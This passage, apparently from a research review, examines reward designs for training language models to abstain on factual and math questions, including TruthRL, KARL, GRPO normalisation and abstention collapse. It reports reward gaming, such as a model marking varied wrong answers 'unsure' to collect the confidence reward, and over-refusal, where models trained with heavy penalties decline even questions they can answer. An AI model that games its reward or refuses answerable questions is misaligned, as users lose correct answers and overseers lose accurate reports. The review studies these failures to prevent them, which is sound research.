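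In several baseline rows, recall is higher than precision. Plain fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a precision of 27.2% and a recall of 29.8% on Natural Questions, which would require the model to answer about 110% of the questions. For the 3B model without alignment, the F1 on Natural Questions is 29.3, but F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it must lie between their values of 26.9 and 24.3.

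The main results for the 8B model don't show these problems. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the trained model's F1 agrees with its precision and recall to within rounding. But the errors in the baselines and ablations are a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

### Independent tests of similar methods

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of InFact. The closest evidence comes from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt five other factuality methods. Two of them, FLAME and FactAlign, train on preferences collected in advance. FLAME uses DPO on pairs of replies ranked by the share of their claims that evidence supports. FactAlign uses KTO, a related algorithm that needs only a good or bad label for each reply instead of pairs. The other three use reinforcement learning.

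None of the five results reproduced in full. For instance, FLAME's improvement in factuality held up in its original setting, but the claim that it does not reduce helpfulness did not. FLAME's replies beat those of an ordinarily trained model 51.2% of the time in the paper but only 37.7% of the time in the reproduction.

Amatya and colleagues then trained all five on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found no substantial improvement over the untrained version. On SimpleQA, FLAME raised precision from 18.1% to 21.5% by answering fewer questions (14.9% instead of 18.8%), and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. Using preferences collected in advance or reinforcement learning made little difference, as in InFact's small comparison. But adding either stage after fine-tuning changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, whereas InFact's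 alignment stage more than doubled the net score on TriviaQA.

The starting models may explain much of this contrast. InFact's original models answered every question, so almost any training that taught them to decline would have raised their precision. The Instruct model already declined 81.2% of SimpleQA's questions before training with any of the five methods, and had far less to gain. InFact could therefore do much less for a model already trained as an assistant by its developer.

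These results are not conclusive either. Amatya and colleagues trained only once with each method, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and often trained for less time than in the original papers. A useful next test would be to apply InFact to an Instruct model and compare the result with plain prompting at the same coverage.

### Other ways to reward or control specificity

InFact gives a vague answer the same reward whether or not the model could have been more specific and still correct. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* instead compares each correct label with the most specific correct label the model produces in several attempts. A generic label earns a positive reward if that label is also generic, but not if it is more specific. This is closer to the goal of getting a model to give the most informative answer it can get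 right.

The weakness is that one lucky guess can raise how specific an answer must be to earn a positive reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of naming the right city. In ten attempts, it will name the city at least once 65% of the time, and "the United States" will then earn no positive reward, even though it is much more likely to be right. Requiring the more specific answer to appear in, say, half of the attempts would fix this.

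Goren and colleagues use their increasingly vague versions of each claim without training the model. They ask it how confident it is in each version and keep the most specific one whose confidence exceeds a threshold. A model that is 30% sure of the hospital where Obama was born, 60% sure of the city and 95% sure of the country would name the city at a threshold of 0.5, name the country at 0.9, and abstain at 0.97. With InFact's reward it should always name the country, so the threshold gives a user more control. In tests of five models on two sets of long answers, choosing among versions this way reduced a combined measure of risk across coverage levels by up to 35.6% compared with deleting doubtful claims. Goren and colleagues also criticize earlier chatbot researchers for treating specific replies as better without checking whether they were true.

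A model can also learn to follow a stated accuracy target. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, had Mistral 7B write short biographies and rate its confidence in each fact. They removed the facts it was least confident in until the rest reached a given accuracy. They then fine-tuned the model on 3,302 of these shortened biographies, with the target accuracy in each prompt.

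The share of new biographies that met a target of 90% accuracy rose from 5.5% to 12.6%. At a target of 100%, it rose from zero to 23.6%, while adding the target to the untrained model's prompt left it at zero. But at a target of 80%, the trained model succeeded only 18.7% of the time. A biography with no errors also meets the 80% target, so the model could have done better at 80% by writing as cautiously as it did at 100%. It seems to have learned to write very cautiously when the target is 100%, but not to adjust its level of detail smoothly for lower targets.

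For long answers, a reward can use the number of true claims instead of a ranking of whole answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds together a measure of precision, the logarithm of the number of supported claims, and a score for overall quality. Each supported claim raises the logarithm by less than the one before, about 0.41 for the second and 0.09 for the eleventh. The count doesn't depend on how specific each claim is, so "born in the United States" adds as much as "born in Honolulu".

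## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

With reinforcement learning, developers don't have to label questions as known or unknown in advance, but the model will learn to abstain only if abstaining earns more reward than a wrong answer.

### Training on accuracy alone

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. One version of the model earned +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Its accuracy on test questions rose from 48.8% to 60.3%, but it declined to answer only 0.2% of them, down from 7.7%, and got 39.5% wrong. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, saw the same pattern when they trained the same model on Natural Questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It stopped declining and got 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong. The two rewards have the same effect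 in GRPO because it rescales rewards within each group.

Abstention disappears under these rewards because training can discourage it but never reinforce it. If at least one reply in a group is correct, an abstention gets the same negative advantage as an error. If none is correct, all the rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the model.

The effect extends to questions that have no answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used PPO to train four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems, rewarding only correct answers, and then tested them on problems with missing or contradictory information. On one such set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 30% of the problems before training and 8% afterward. In one example, a trained model invented the missing number and solved the problem as if the number had been given.

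### How TruthRL scores a group of replies

TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, changes only the reward. Each training step works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of replies to the same question.
2. Another language model compares each reply with the answer key and labels it correct, wrong or an abstention.
3. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.
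4. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. Training raises the probability of replies with positive advantages and lowers that of replies with negative ones. A limit on each update and a small KL penalty keep the changes gradual.

Suppose a group has one correct answer, one abstention and one error. With the three-valued reward, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.82.

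| Reply | Accuracy-only reward | Advantage | TruthRL reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | +1.41 | +1 | +1.22 |
| Abstention | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | −1 | −0.71 | −1 | −1.22 |

TruthRL neither encourages nor discourages the abstention here, because the rewards for the correct answer and the error cancel out. The abstention's advantage would be +0.30 if the group had a second error, and −0.30 if it had a second correct answer instead.

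In general, if a group of G replies has c correct answers and w wrong ones, and each error costs L, the average reward is (c − Lw)/G. An abstention earns 0, so it has a positive advantage when Lw is greater than c, which rearranges to

c/(c + w) < L/(1 + L)

The left side is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, and the right side is the break-even confidence. GRPO therefore applies the break-even rule to the model's own samples. With TruthRL's penalty of 1, GRPO encourages abstaining when wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

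Wei and colleagues describe this slightly differently, classifying every group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention. But in a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six errors, the abstention's advantage is +0.90, so training encourages it. This is right at this penalty, because a model that is correct one time in seven should abstain.

### What the reward achieved

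The table compares methods, all using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on CRAG with the web pages supplied. The last column is the truthfulness score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| SFT on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
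| Reinforcement learning, accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

TruthRL's rate of correct answers was 3.7 points lower than with accuracy-only training, and its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower, so it avoided more than five errors for each correct answer it lost. If the accuracy-only model had declined as many questions as TruthRL, chosen at random, it would have gotten only about 46% right.

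On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL declined 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the accuracy-only model got nearly all of them wrong. TruthRL also did well on questions that name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger. Errors on these fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the improvement must have come from correct answers, which rose from 49.5% to 68.9%.

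The model was trained only on CRAG, but its errors also fell on three other datasets. The hardest was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Without documents, the model's error rate on MuSiQue fell from 64.7% to 16.0%, but it answered only 8.2% of the questions correctly. It would have scored higher by declining every question, so it was still overconfident about questions unlike those in its training.

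### Which parts of the method matter

Wei and colleagues also tested several changes to TruthRL. The "unknown" labels slightly lowered TruthRL's average score, but when the reward was otherwise based only on accuracy, they raised the average from 4.5 to 11.7, still far below plain TruthRL's 25.6, because abstaining could then be rewarded. One possible reason the labels hurt TruthRL is that, as the paper states the rule, any reply other than an abstention to an "unknown" question receives −1, even if the model has learned the correct answer during training.

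**Online and offline training.** With the same starting model and documents, DPO averaged −10.1. Repeating DPO with new preference pairs raised the average to 12.6 by the third round, but the average fell to −2.0 in the fourth. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence for online training, in which the model learns from its current replies.

The comparison is not entirely fair to DPO. Its training pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer only for questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. For all other questions, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. So DPO would almost never train the model to abstain on a question it got right 5% of the time, whereas TruthRL's reward would. The first DPO model declined only about 6% of CRAG's questions. In InFact's small comparison, where the pairs ranked abstentions above errors for a much wider range of questions, DPO and PPO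 performed about equally. A better test would build DPO pairs that favor abstaining whenever fewer than half of the sampled answers are right.

When a simple rule replaced the language model as grader during training, truthfulness on CRAG fell from 37.2 to −3.6. The error rate was also 3.6%, so the model got essentially nothing right and declined about 96% of the questions. A strict rule probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording. If it accepts only half of them, a model that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 40% of the time. Abstaining will then look like the better choice, and a model that learns to abstain will be correctly following a faulty reward.

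The choice of grader mattered much less when testing the finished model. Three different language models gave it truthfulness scores between 35.6 and 39.7.

The gains were smallest for the largest models. On CRAG, TruthRL raised truthfulness by 25.5 points for a 3B Llama model, 31.9 for the 8B model and 8.5 for the 70B model, which had less room to improve because its truthfulness score started at 32.1. Among Qwen models, the gain was about 22 points at 3B and 7B, and 10.9 at 32B.

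The models write out their reasoning before answering, so Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding useful reasoning. They combined a reasoning score with the original reward in three ways, and none improved truthfulness. The additive version raised the score for reasoning quality from 56.6 to 59.1 but lowered truthfulness to 36.1.

The multiplicative version multiplies the original reward by 1 plus the reasoning score. Oddly, a wrong answer then earns −2 if its reasoning is useful but only −1 if its reasoning is useless. The third version applies the reasoning score only to correct answers. A correct answer with poor reasoning then earns 0, the same as an abstention.

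### Is zero the right reward for an abstention?

TruthRL gives a reward of 0 for abstaining. Wei and colleagues also trained models with rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, and concluded that 0 gives the best balance. The table's first five columns describe the three trained models on CRAG. The last three show how each model would score if an abstention were worth −0.5, 0 or +0.5 points at test time.

| Abstention reward in training | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Worth −0.5 | Worth 0 | Worth +0.5 |
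|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

The published comparison uses only the "worth 0" column, which is the scoring rule that the middle model was trained on. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher. The two models tie when an abstention is worth about 0.26 points, so a developer who values it more than that should prefer the more cautious +0.5 model. The paper varies the value of an abstention in another test, but only to compare TruthRL with other methods.

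Training also seems to have moved the threshold roughly as intended. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to +0.5 raises the break-even confidence from 0.50 to 0.75, so the additional questions the model declines should be ones it would get right 50% to 75% of the time. It declined another 9.7% of the questions and lost 6.1 points of correct answers, or 63% of the additional abstentions. The results fit less well for the increase from −0.5 to 0, where only about 13% of the additional abstentions replaced a correct answer, compared with an expected 25% to 50%. The model trained with −0.5 was apparently guessing on many questions where abstaining would have earned it a higher expected reward.

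### Training a separate model for each penalty

Raising the abstention reward to +0.5 gives an ideal model the same confidence threshold for answering as raising the error penalty to 3. Mohamadi and colleagues vary the penalty instead, in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. They train a separate model for each penalty and state the penalty in the prompt for math problems. They developed the method after finding that frontier models largely ignored penalties stated only in a prompt.

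They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 2,538 others.

| Training penalty L | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The first increase in the penalty, from 0 to 1, avoids about six errors for each correct answer lost. The last, from 5 to 10, loses about 7.6 correct answers for each error avoided, so it is worthwhile only if an error is at least that many times as harmful as a correct answer is useful.

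The model trained for a given penalty did not always score best at that penalty. With a penalty of 2 points per error, the L = 1 model scored 0.753 per problem and the L = 2 model scored 0.749. The L = 2 model likewise beat the L = 5 model at a penalty of 5. These gaps are small, so a developer should test neighboring models before choosing one. The grader also marked some answers wrong only because they were written differently from the key. These made up 10% to 21% of the answers marked wrong, depending on the model, and they matter more as the penalty rises.

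In a more controlled experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The prompt allowed the model to abstain but didn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model could learn how large it was only from the rewards. Models trained with penalties of 1 to 10 got under 2% of the puzzles wrong, compared with about 15% without a penalty. They declined most of the hard puzzles and few of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle.

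A single model that adjusts to whatever penalty the prompt states would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by drawing the penalty at random from the five values in the table and stating it in each MATH prompt. The model abstained more at higher stated penalties, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest, compared with 34 for the separate models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values. The stated penalty seems to have had little effect on the model's answers, and a model that doesn't use the stated penalty is effectively trained on the average.

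This may be a problem with the training rather than a basic limit. When He and colleagues trained a small model with a different precision target in each prompt, its abstention rate varied by about 30 points across the targets.

Mohamadi and colleagues also combined separate models by giving each MATH problem to the most cautious model first and passing it to the next if that model abstained. With all five models, this sequence answered 90.0% of problems correctly and 10.0% incorrectly, using an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the no-penalty model did slightly better, at 91.1% correct, but needed about ten times as many attempts. Leaving out the no-penalty model, which came last in the sequence, lowered errors to 6.9% and correct answers to 88.5%, a sensible choice when the user would rather have no answer than a guess.

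### A model has to try abstaining first

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of abstention rewards, keeping +1 for correct answers and −1 for errors. It used GRPO to train two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell shows the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

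| Abstention reward | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

In the first row, neither model abstained, as expected. Each question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, which is also the break-even confidence, and abstaining is therefore never better than guessing. Further down the table, the same reward had very different effects on the two models, so a developer can't simply copy a reward that worked for another model. With a reward of 0.3, Granite declined every question, while Qwen cut its errors by more than two-thirds from its original 32.5%.

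Granite did not learn to abstain through reinforcement learning on open-ended math problems. Before training, it declined about 0.03% of problems even when the prompt allowed it to. GRPO sampled eight replies per problem, so only about one group in 400 would have included an abstention to reward. After training, Granite got 66% of problems right and 34% wrong, and declined none.

Jha and colleagues got around this by using SFT before reinforcement learning. In the SFT data, they replaced 30% of the target answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know". The resulting model got 35% of the math problems right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 39%. A version that used "I don't know" only for questions the original model had gotten wrong did worse, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. They suspect this version's SFT data contained too many abstentions, about 60%, for reinforcement learning to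 correct.

Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the random version reduced errors by 8 points but also reduced correct answers by 31 points, so it is better only if one error is worse than losing about four correct answers. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The experiment does show that some models need to learn to say "I don't know" before a reward can teach them when to say it.

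### Rewards that follow what the model knows

TruthRL gives an abstention the same reward on every question. Gao and colleagues argue that this makes models too cautious early in training. They found that most of the groups that affect abstention contained only errors and abstentions. An abstention always has a positive advantage in such groups, so the model can learn to decline before it learns to answer better. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, training stops.

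Their method, KARL, sets the reward by checking whether the group contains a correct answer:

- If it does, a correct answer earns +1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1.
- If it doesn't, an abstention earns +1 and an error −1.

The reward depends on the model's current replies, so it doesn't rely on fixed labels that could go out of date. KARL also trains in two stages. In the first, part of the data uses an accuracy-only reward. Groups with only errors and abstentions have no effect on that part, so training there focuses on finding correct answers. In the second stage, all the data uses the rule above, which turns the errors that persist into abstentions.

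This rule favors answering much more than TruthRL's does. Suppose a group has seven answers and one abstention, and each answer has the same independent chance q of being right. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the abstention has a positive expected advantage only if

(1 − q)⁷ > q

which means q must be below about 0.20. TruthRL's threshold is 0.50. KARL's threshold also depends on the group size, and falls to about 0.13 with 16 replies, because a larger group is more likely to include a lucky guess. So a developer who samples more replies to get a better estimate of what the model knows will also encourage it to guess.

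The results fit this. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Natural Questions with both methods and tested it on four datasets, including BioASQ, which covers biomedicine, and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. KARL gave more correct answers on all four, but also more wrong ones. The last column shows the error penalty at which the two methods would tie.

| Test | TruthRL, correct / wrong | KARL, correct / wrong | Tie at L |
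|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9% / 11.5% | 42.7% / 16.7% | 1.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.4% / 6.3% | 67.9% / 8.6% | 2.8 |
| BioASQ | 39.0% / 4.0% | 57.7% / 9.5% | 3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 71.9% / 10.0% | 80.0% / 10.9% | 9.0 |

At a penalty of 1, KARL is better in every comparison. At a penalty of 3, TruthRL is better on Natural Questions and slightly better on TriviaQA. The figures are also an independent check on TruthRL, which cut errors on Natural Questions from 55.3% to 11.5% but lowered correct answers from 38.7% to 34.9%.

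Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score that simplifies to T + U(1 − U), where T is the share of questions answered correctly and U the share declined. The score is seriously flawed because once a model declines more than half of the questions, turning another error into an abstention lowers its score. TruthRL was past that point on Natural Questions, where it declined 53.6%. The table's counts of correct and wrong answers are a better basis for comparison.

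In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also use the sampled group to estimate the model's confidence, but they adjust the advantage of an abstention continuously during GRPO training. On AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 datasets, they report the best abstention F1 in five of six categories with no loss of accuracy. However, their method beat a fixed three-valued reward on only 17 of the 31 datasets, and if the two were equally good, a split at least that favorable would occur more than a third of the time. The idea is reasonable, but this is weak evidence that it improves on the simpler reward.

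*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) describes another design, FISCORE, which judges each sampled answer separately. The model always writes an answer and then marks it "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. A separate program groups ten sampled answers by meaning. The model earns a point for marking an answer "sure" if at least five samples agree with it, or "unsure" if fewer do. If six samples name Honolulu and the other four name different cities, "sure" is the right mark for Honolulu and "unsure" is right for each of the others. A single label for the whole question would treat all these answers alike.

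FISCORE needs a second reward, for correct answers. Without it, the model learned to give varied wrong answers and mark them all "unsure", which earned the full confidence reward. Even with the second reward, the confidence reward can encourage the model to mark wrong answers "sure". If eight of ten samples give the same wrong answer, the model earns a point for marking it "sure" and nothing for marking it "unsure".

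An and Xu trained models on simple facts from ParaRel and measured reliability with a score that combines how well they answer known questions and decline unknown ones. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B scored 70.8 with FISCORE, 65.0 with a reward based on one uncertainty value per question, and 49.5 with R-Tuning. On ParaRel, R-Tuning scored higher, with 79.0 to FISCORE's 74.3. FISCORE's main advantage is therefore that it transfers better to new questions. However, the model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 37.1% to 21.7%.

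### Questions that nobody could answer

The methods above are mostly for questions assumed to have a correct answer, which the model may or may not be able to find. Shi and colleagues instead teach models to recognize problems that can't be solved. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite math problems to remove a necessary fact or make it vague, and replaced 10% of the training set with the rewritten problems. "I don't know" earns 1 point on these problems and 0 on ordinary ones, where only a correct answer earns a point. A manual check found that about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites were unanswerable, so the model is rewarded for saying "I don't know" to some problems that can be solved.

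With this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the problems in the unanswerable set where it had declined 8% after accuracy-only training. Its accuracy stayed at 72% on one set of ordinary problems, but fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school math and from 57% to 50% on a small competition set. The smallest model, with 1.5B parameters, hardly learned to decline until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

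This reward never charges for a wrong answer, but it can still make a model give up on hard problems. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and q the chance of solving it if it isn't. Answering has an expected reward of (1 − u)q and abstaining has one of u, so abstaining is better when

u > q/(1 + q)

If the model has a 90% chance of solving an answerable problem, it should decline only when u is above 0.47. If its chance is 20%, it should decline when u is above 0.17. A model may therefore decline a problem because it is difficult, even though it is probably answerable.

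Shi and colleagues also report that the effect of training carries over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set that includes questions such as where all aliens are located, up from 9%. But every question in that set was unanswerable, so a model that always said "I don't know" would have scored 100%. All the answerable questions they tested were about math, so we can't tell whether the model had learned to distinguish answerable from unanswerable factual questions or had just become reluctant to answer questions outside math.

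When a question lacks information needed to answer it, "I don't know" is an incomplete reply because it doesn't tell the user what is missing. Mohamadi and colleagues describe Abstain-R1, a method that rewards a model for declining such questions and for explaining what is missing, in a form that a grader can check. For example, a user who learns that a problem omits the speed of a train can supply it and ask again.

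## When error penalties teach a model to refuse everything

Rewarding abstention or penalizing errors too heavily can teach a model to refuse every question. Granite declined every medical question when Jha and colleagues gave 0.3 points for an abstention, and a small Qwen model declined every logic puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues raised the error penalty to 20. Under the break-even rule, both models should still have answered some questions, since they almost certainly knew some answers well enough to clear the threshold.

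In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, training drives a simplified model toward refusing everything, including questions it would get right. They then produce the same collapse in real language models.

### Why nothing pulls the model back

Let a be the probability that the model answers a question instead of abstaining. Training changes a by changing its log-odds v, where a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). A small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001.

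If answering has an expected score of s and abstaining scores 0, the model's expected score is a × s. The reward therefore pushes v with a force of

a(1 − a) × s

The KL penalty pulls v back toward its starting value v₀ with a force of

a(1 − a) × β(v₀ − v)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Both forces contain the factor a(1 − a), so both fade as the model stops answering.

Suppose the error penalty L is 4.5, which puts the break-even confidence at 0.82. The model gets 25% of the hard questions right and 95% of the easy ones, and 80% of the training questions are hard. The expected score is then 0.73 for answering an easy question and −3.13 for answering a hard one, which averages −2.36 over the training questions. The table shows the two forces, assuming that one value of v controls every question, the model starts by answering 88% of them, and β is 0.001.

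| Probability of answering | Factor a(1 − a) | Push toward abstaining | Pull back toward the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.023 | 0.00007 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0024 | 0.000009 |

The shrinking factor keeps the pull always below 1% of the push. Without it, the pull in the last row would be 0.009, nearly four times the push, and the decline would stop.

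The KL penalty does little to discourage a model from refusing everything. For a model that started by answering 88% of questions, the penalty for refusing all of them is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.002 points per question. Answering everything loses 2.36 points per question.

The collapse slows but doesn't stop. When a is small, each unit of training adds about the same amount to 1/a, so a falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The average reward rises toward zero at the same rate, so ten times as much training brings it about ten times closer.

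The effect of a bonus for varied replies, which developers often add to keep a model exploring, fades in the same way. Reversing the KL penalty, so that it measures how badly the new model predicts the old model's replies, does create a lasting push toward answering. But it only keeps the answer rate from falling much below β, and a model that answers one question in a thousand is of little use.

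### The conditions for collapse

Che and colleagues identify three conditions, and in their simplified model removing any one of them prevents the collapse.

Error penalties can teach a model to refuse everything only if answering everything would lose points on the training questions, meaning that the model's average accuracy is below the break-even confidence. In one simulation, the model had a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, for an average of 55%. Training worked well with a penalty of 1, where the break-even confidence is only 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, the trained model answered nothing, even when its internal signal was good enough to justify answering 47% of the questions.

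The questions must also share one limited signal. If the model could set v separately for each question, v would rise for easy questions and fall for hard ones, and the model would end up close to the break-even rule. In the simplified model, v is a common baseline plus a bonus that depends on how familiar the question looks, and the signal behind the bonus can only vary between 0 and 1. If the hard questions lower the baseline to −10 and the largest possible bonus is 4, the model answers even a question that gets the full bonus only 0.25% of the time.

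Finally, a model can learn to refuse everything only if it can abstain instead of answering during training. Che and colleagues propose preventing this by having the model always answer and report its confidence separately.

The proof covers a gate that has four parameters and takes a single signal as input. It extends to models that write whole replies only if answers and refusals depend on separate parameters. An ordinary transformer uses the same parameters for both, so only experiments support the claim that real language models collapse into refusing everything.

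Many models may lose more points than they gain at the start of training, even with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero at its launch in 2025. However, a developer's training questions may be much easier than that test.

### How GRPO erases the penalty

The forces above act as described only when training uses the rewards at their actual size. GRPO instead divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation, which can remove the error penalty altogether.

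Take a group of eight replies with one answer and seven abstentions. If the answer earns a reward r, the group's average is r/8 and its standard deviation is |r|√7/8. The answer's advantage is therefore

(r − r/8) ÷ (|r|√7/8) = ±√7

or about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The size of r cancels out, so a penalty of 100 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

Now suppose the penalty is 4.5 and the model has a 70% chance of being right. Answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 4.5 × 0.3 = −0.65, so the model should abstain. But the average advantage of a lone answer is 2.65 × (0.7 − 0.3) = +1.06, so GRPO makes answering more likely. The model learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5, although the penalty was meant to make it abstain below 0.82.

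The penalty matters again when a group contains several answers, because right and wrong answers can then appear together, and the penalty can be compared with the reward for a right answer. For a question in this range, GRPO therefore pushes the answer rate up when it is low and down when it is high. A calculation over every possible group of eight for the 70% question shows that these pushes balance at an answer rate of roughly 70%, although the intended rate is zero. Che and colleagues show that with large groups, the balance point falls in inverse proportion to group size. A developer who changes the group size to save computation may therefore also change how often the model abstains.

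Subtracting the average without dividing restores the intended threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) point out in *Honesty Is a Race* that He and colleagues left out the division for this reason when they trained a model to follow stated confidence targets.

It doesn't help to discard groups in which every reply earns the same reward and sample new ones. Each training step becomes more effective but needs more replies, and Che and colleagues prove that the two effects cancel exactly. When the model answers 0.1% of the time, a group of eight replies contains no answer 99.2% of the time, so getting one useful group means sampling about 125.

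They confirmed that the penalty is erased, both by calculation and by training a four-number gate on real questions. Once answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same push. They didn't test this by training a whole language model with GRPO. The arithmetic for a lone answer is hard to dispute, but how much it matters in practice depends on how often a group contains only one answer.

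### Collapse in real language models

For their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model got 15% to 35% of its sampled answers right on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% right on the rest. They used RLOO, which compares each reply with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the erased penalty can't explain the result. Each reply had to start with a marker for either answering or refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly from the model.

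They measured that probability on 500 separate questions from the easy group. The table gives the median.

| Run | Before training | Step 10 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, three runs | 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.008 | below 0.00002 |
| 1.5B, control runs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, one run | 0.555 | near zero | 1.0 |
| 7B, control run | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

The smaller model kept its ability to answer correctly throughout training, and was right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Che and colleagues sampled 256 forced answers per question, enough to be statistically confident that between 432 and 461 of the 500 questions stayed above the break-even confidence at every check.

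The control runs used the same questions, random numbers and KL penalty but ignored the rewards on hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. This is strong evidence that the rewards on hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones.

The 7B model started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it knew. It also collapsed by step 10, and its median answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, as the theory allows. Training slowly strengthens the shared signal until the easy questions stand out again, but the time this takes increases exponentially with how far the signal has to grow. The median returned to 1.0 but the average only to 0.65, so the model still refused about a third of the time on questions it could answer. There was only one run at this size, so it is unknown whether other 7B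 models would recover sooner, later or at all.

Grading errors are too small to explain the collapse. A manual check of 3,600 grades found that the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong, mostly on hard questions. Correcting for this raises average accuracy on the training mix to about 46%, still far below the 82% needed.

### What the training log shows

During a collapse, the average reward rises and the number of wrong answers falls. In the example with 80% hard questions, a model that answers everything averages −2.36, one that refuses everything averages 0, and the ideal model, which answers only the easy questions, averages 0.15. Total refusal therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement, and its reward curve would look almost the same as that of a successful run.

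Several other measurements can reveal the problem:

- The answer rate on a fixed set of questions that the starting model reliably gets right. In the 1.5B runs this would have raised the alarm within ten steps.
- Whether the average reward ever rises above the reward for abstaining. A curve that levels off just below zero suggests that the model has stopped answering.
- The share of groups made up entirely of abstentions, counted separately for easy and hard questions. On hard questions such groups are what the developer wants.
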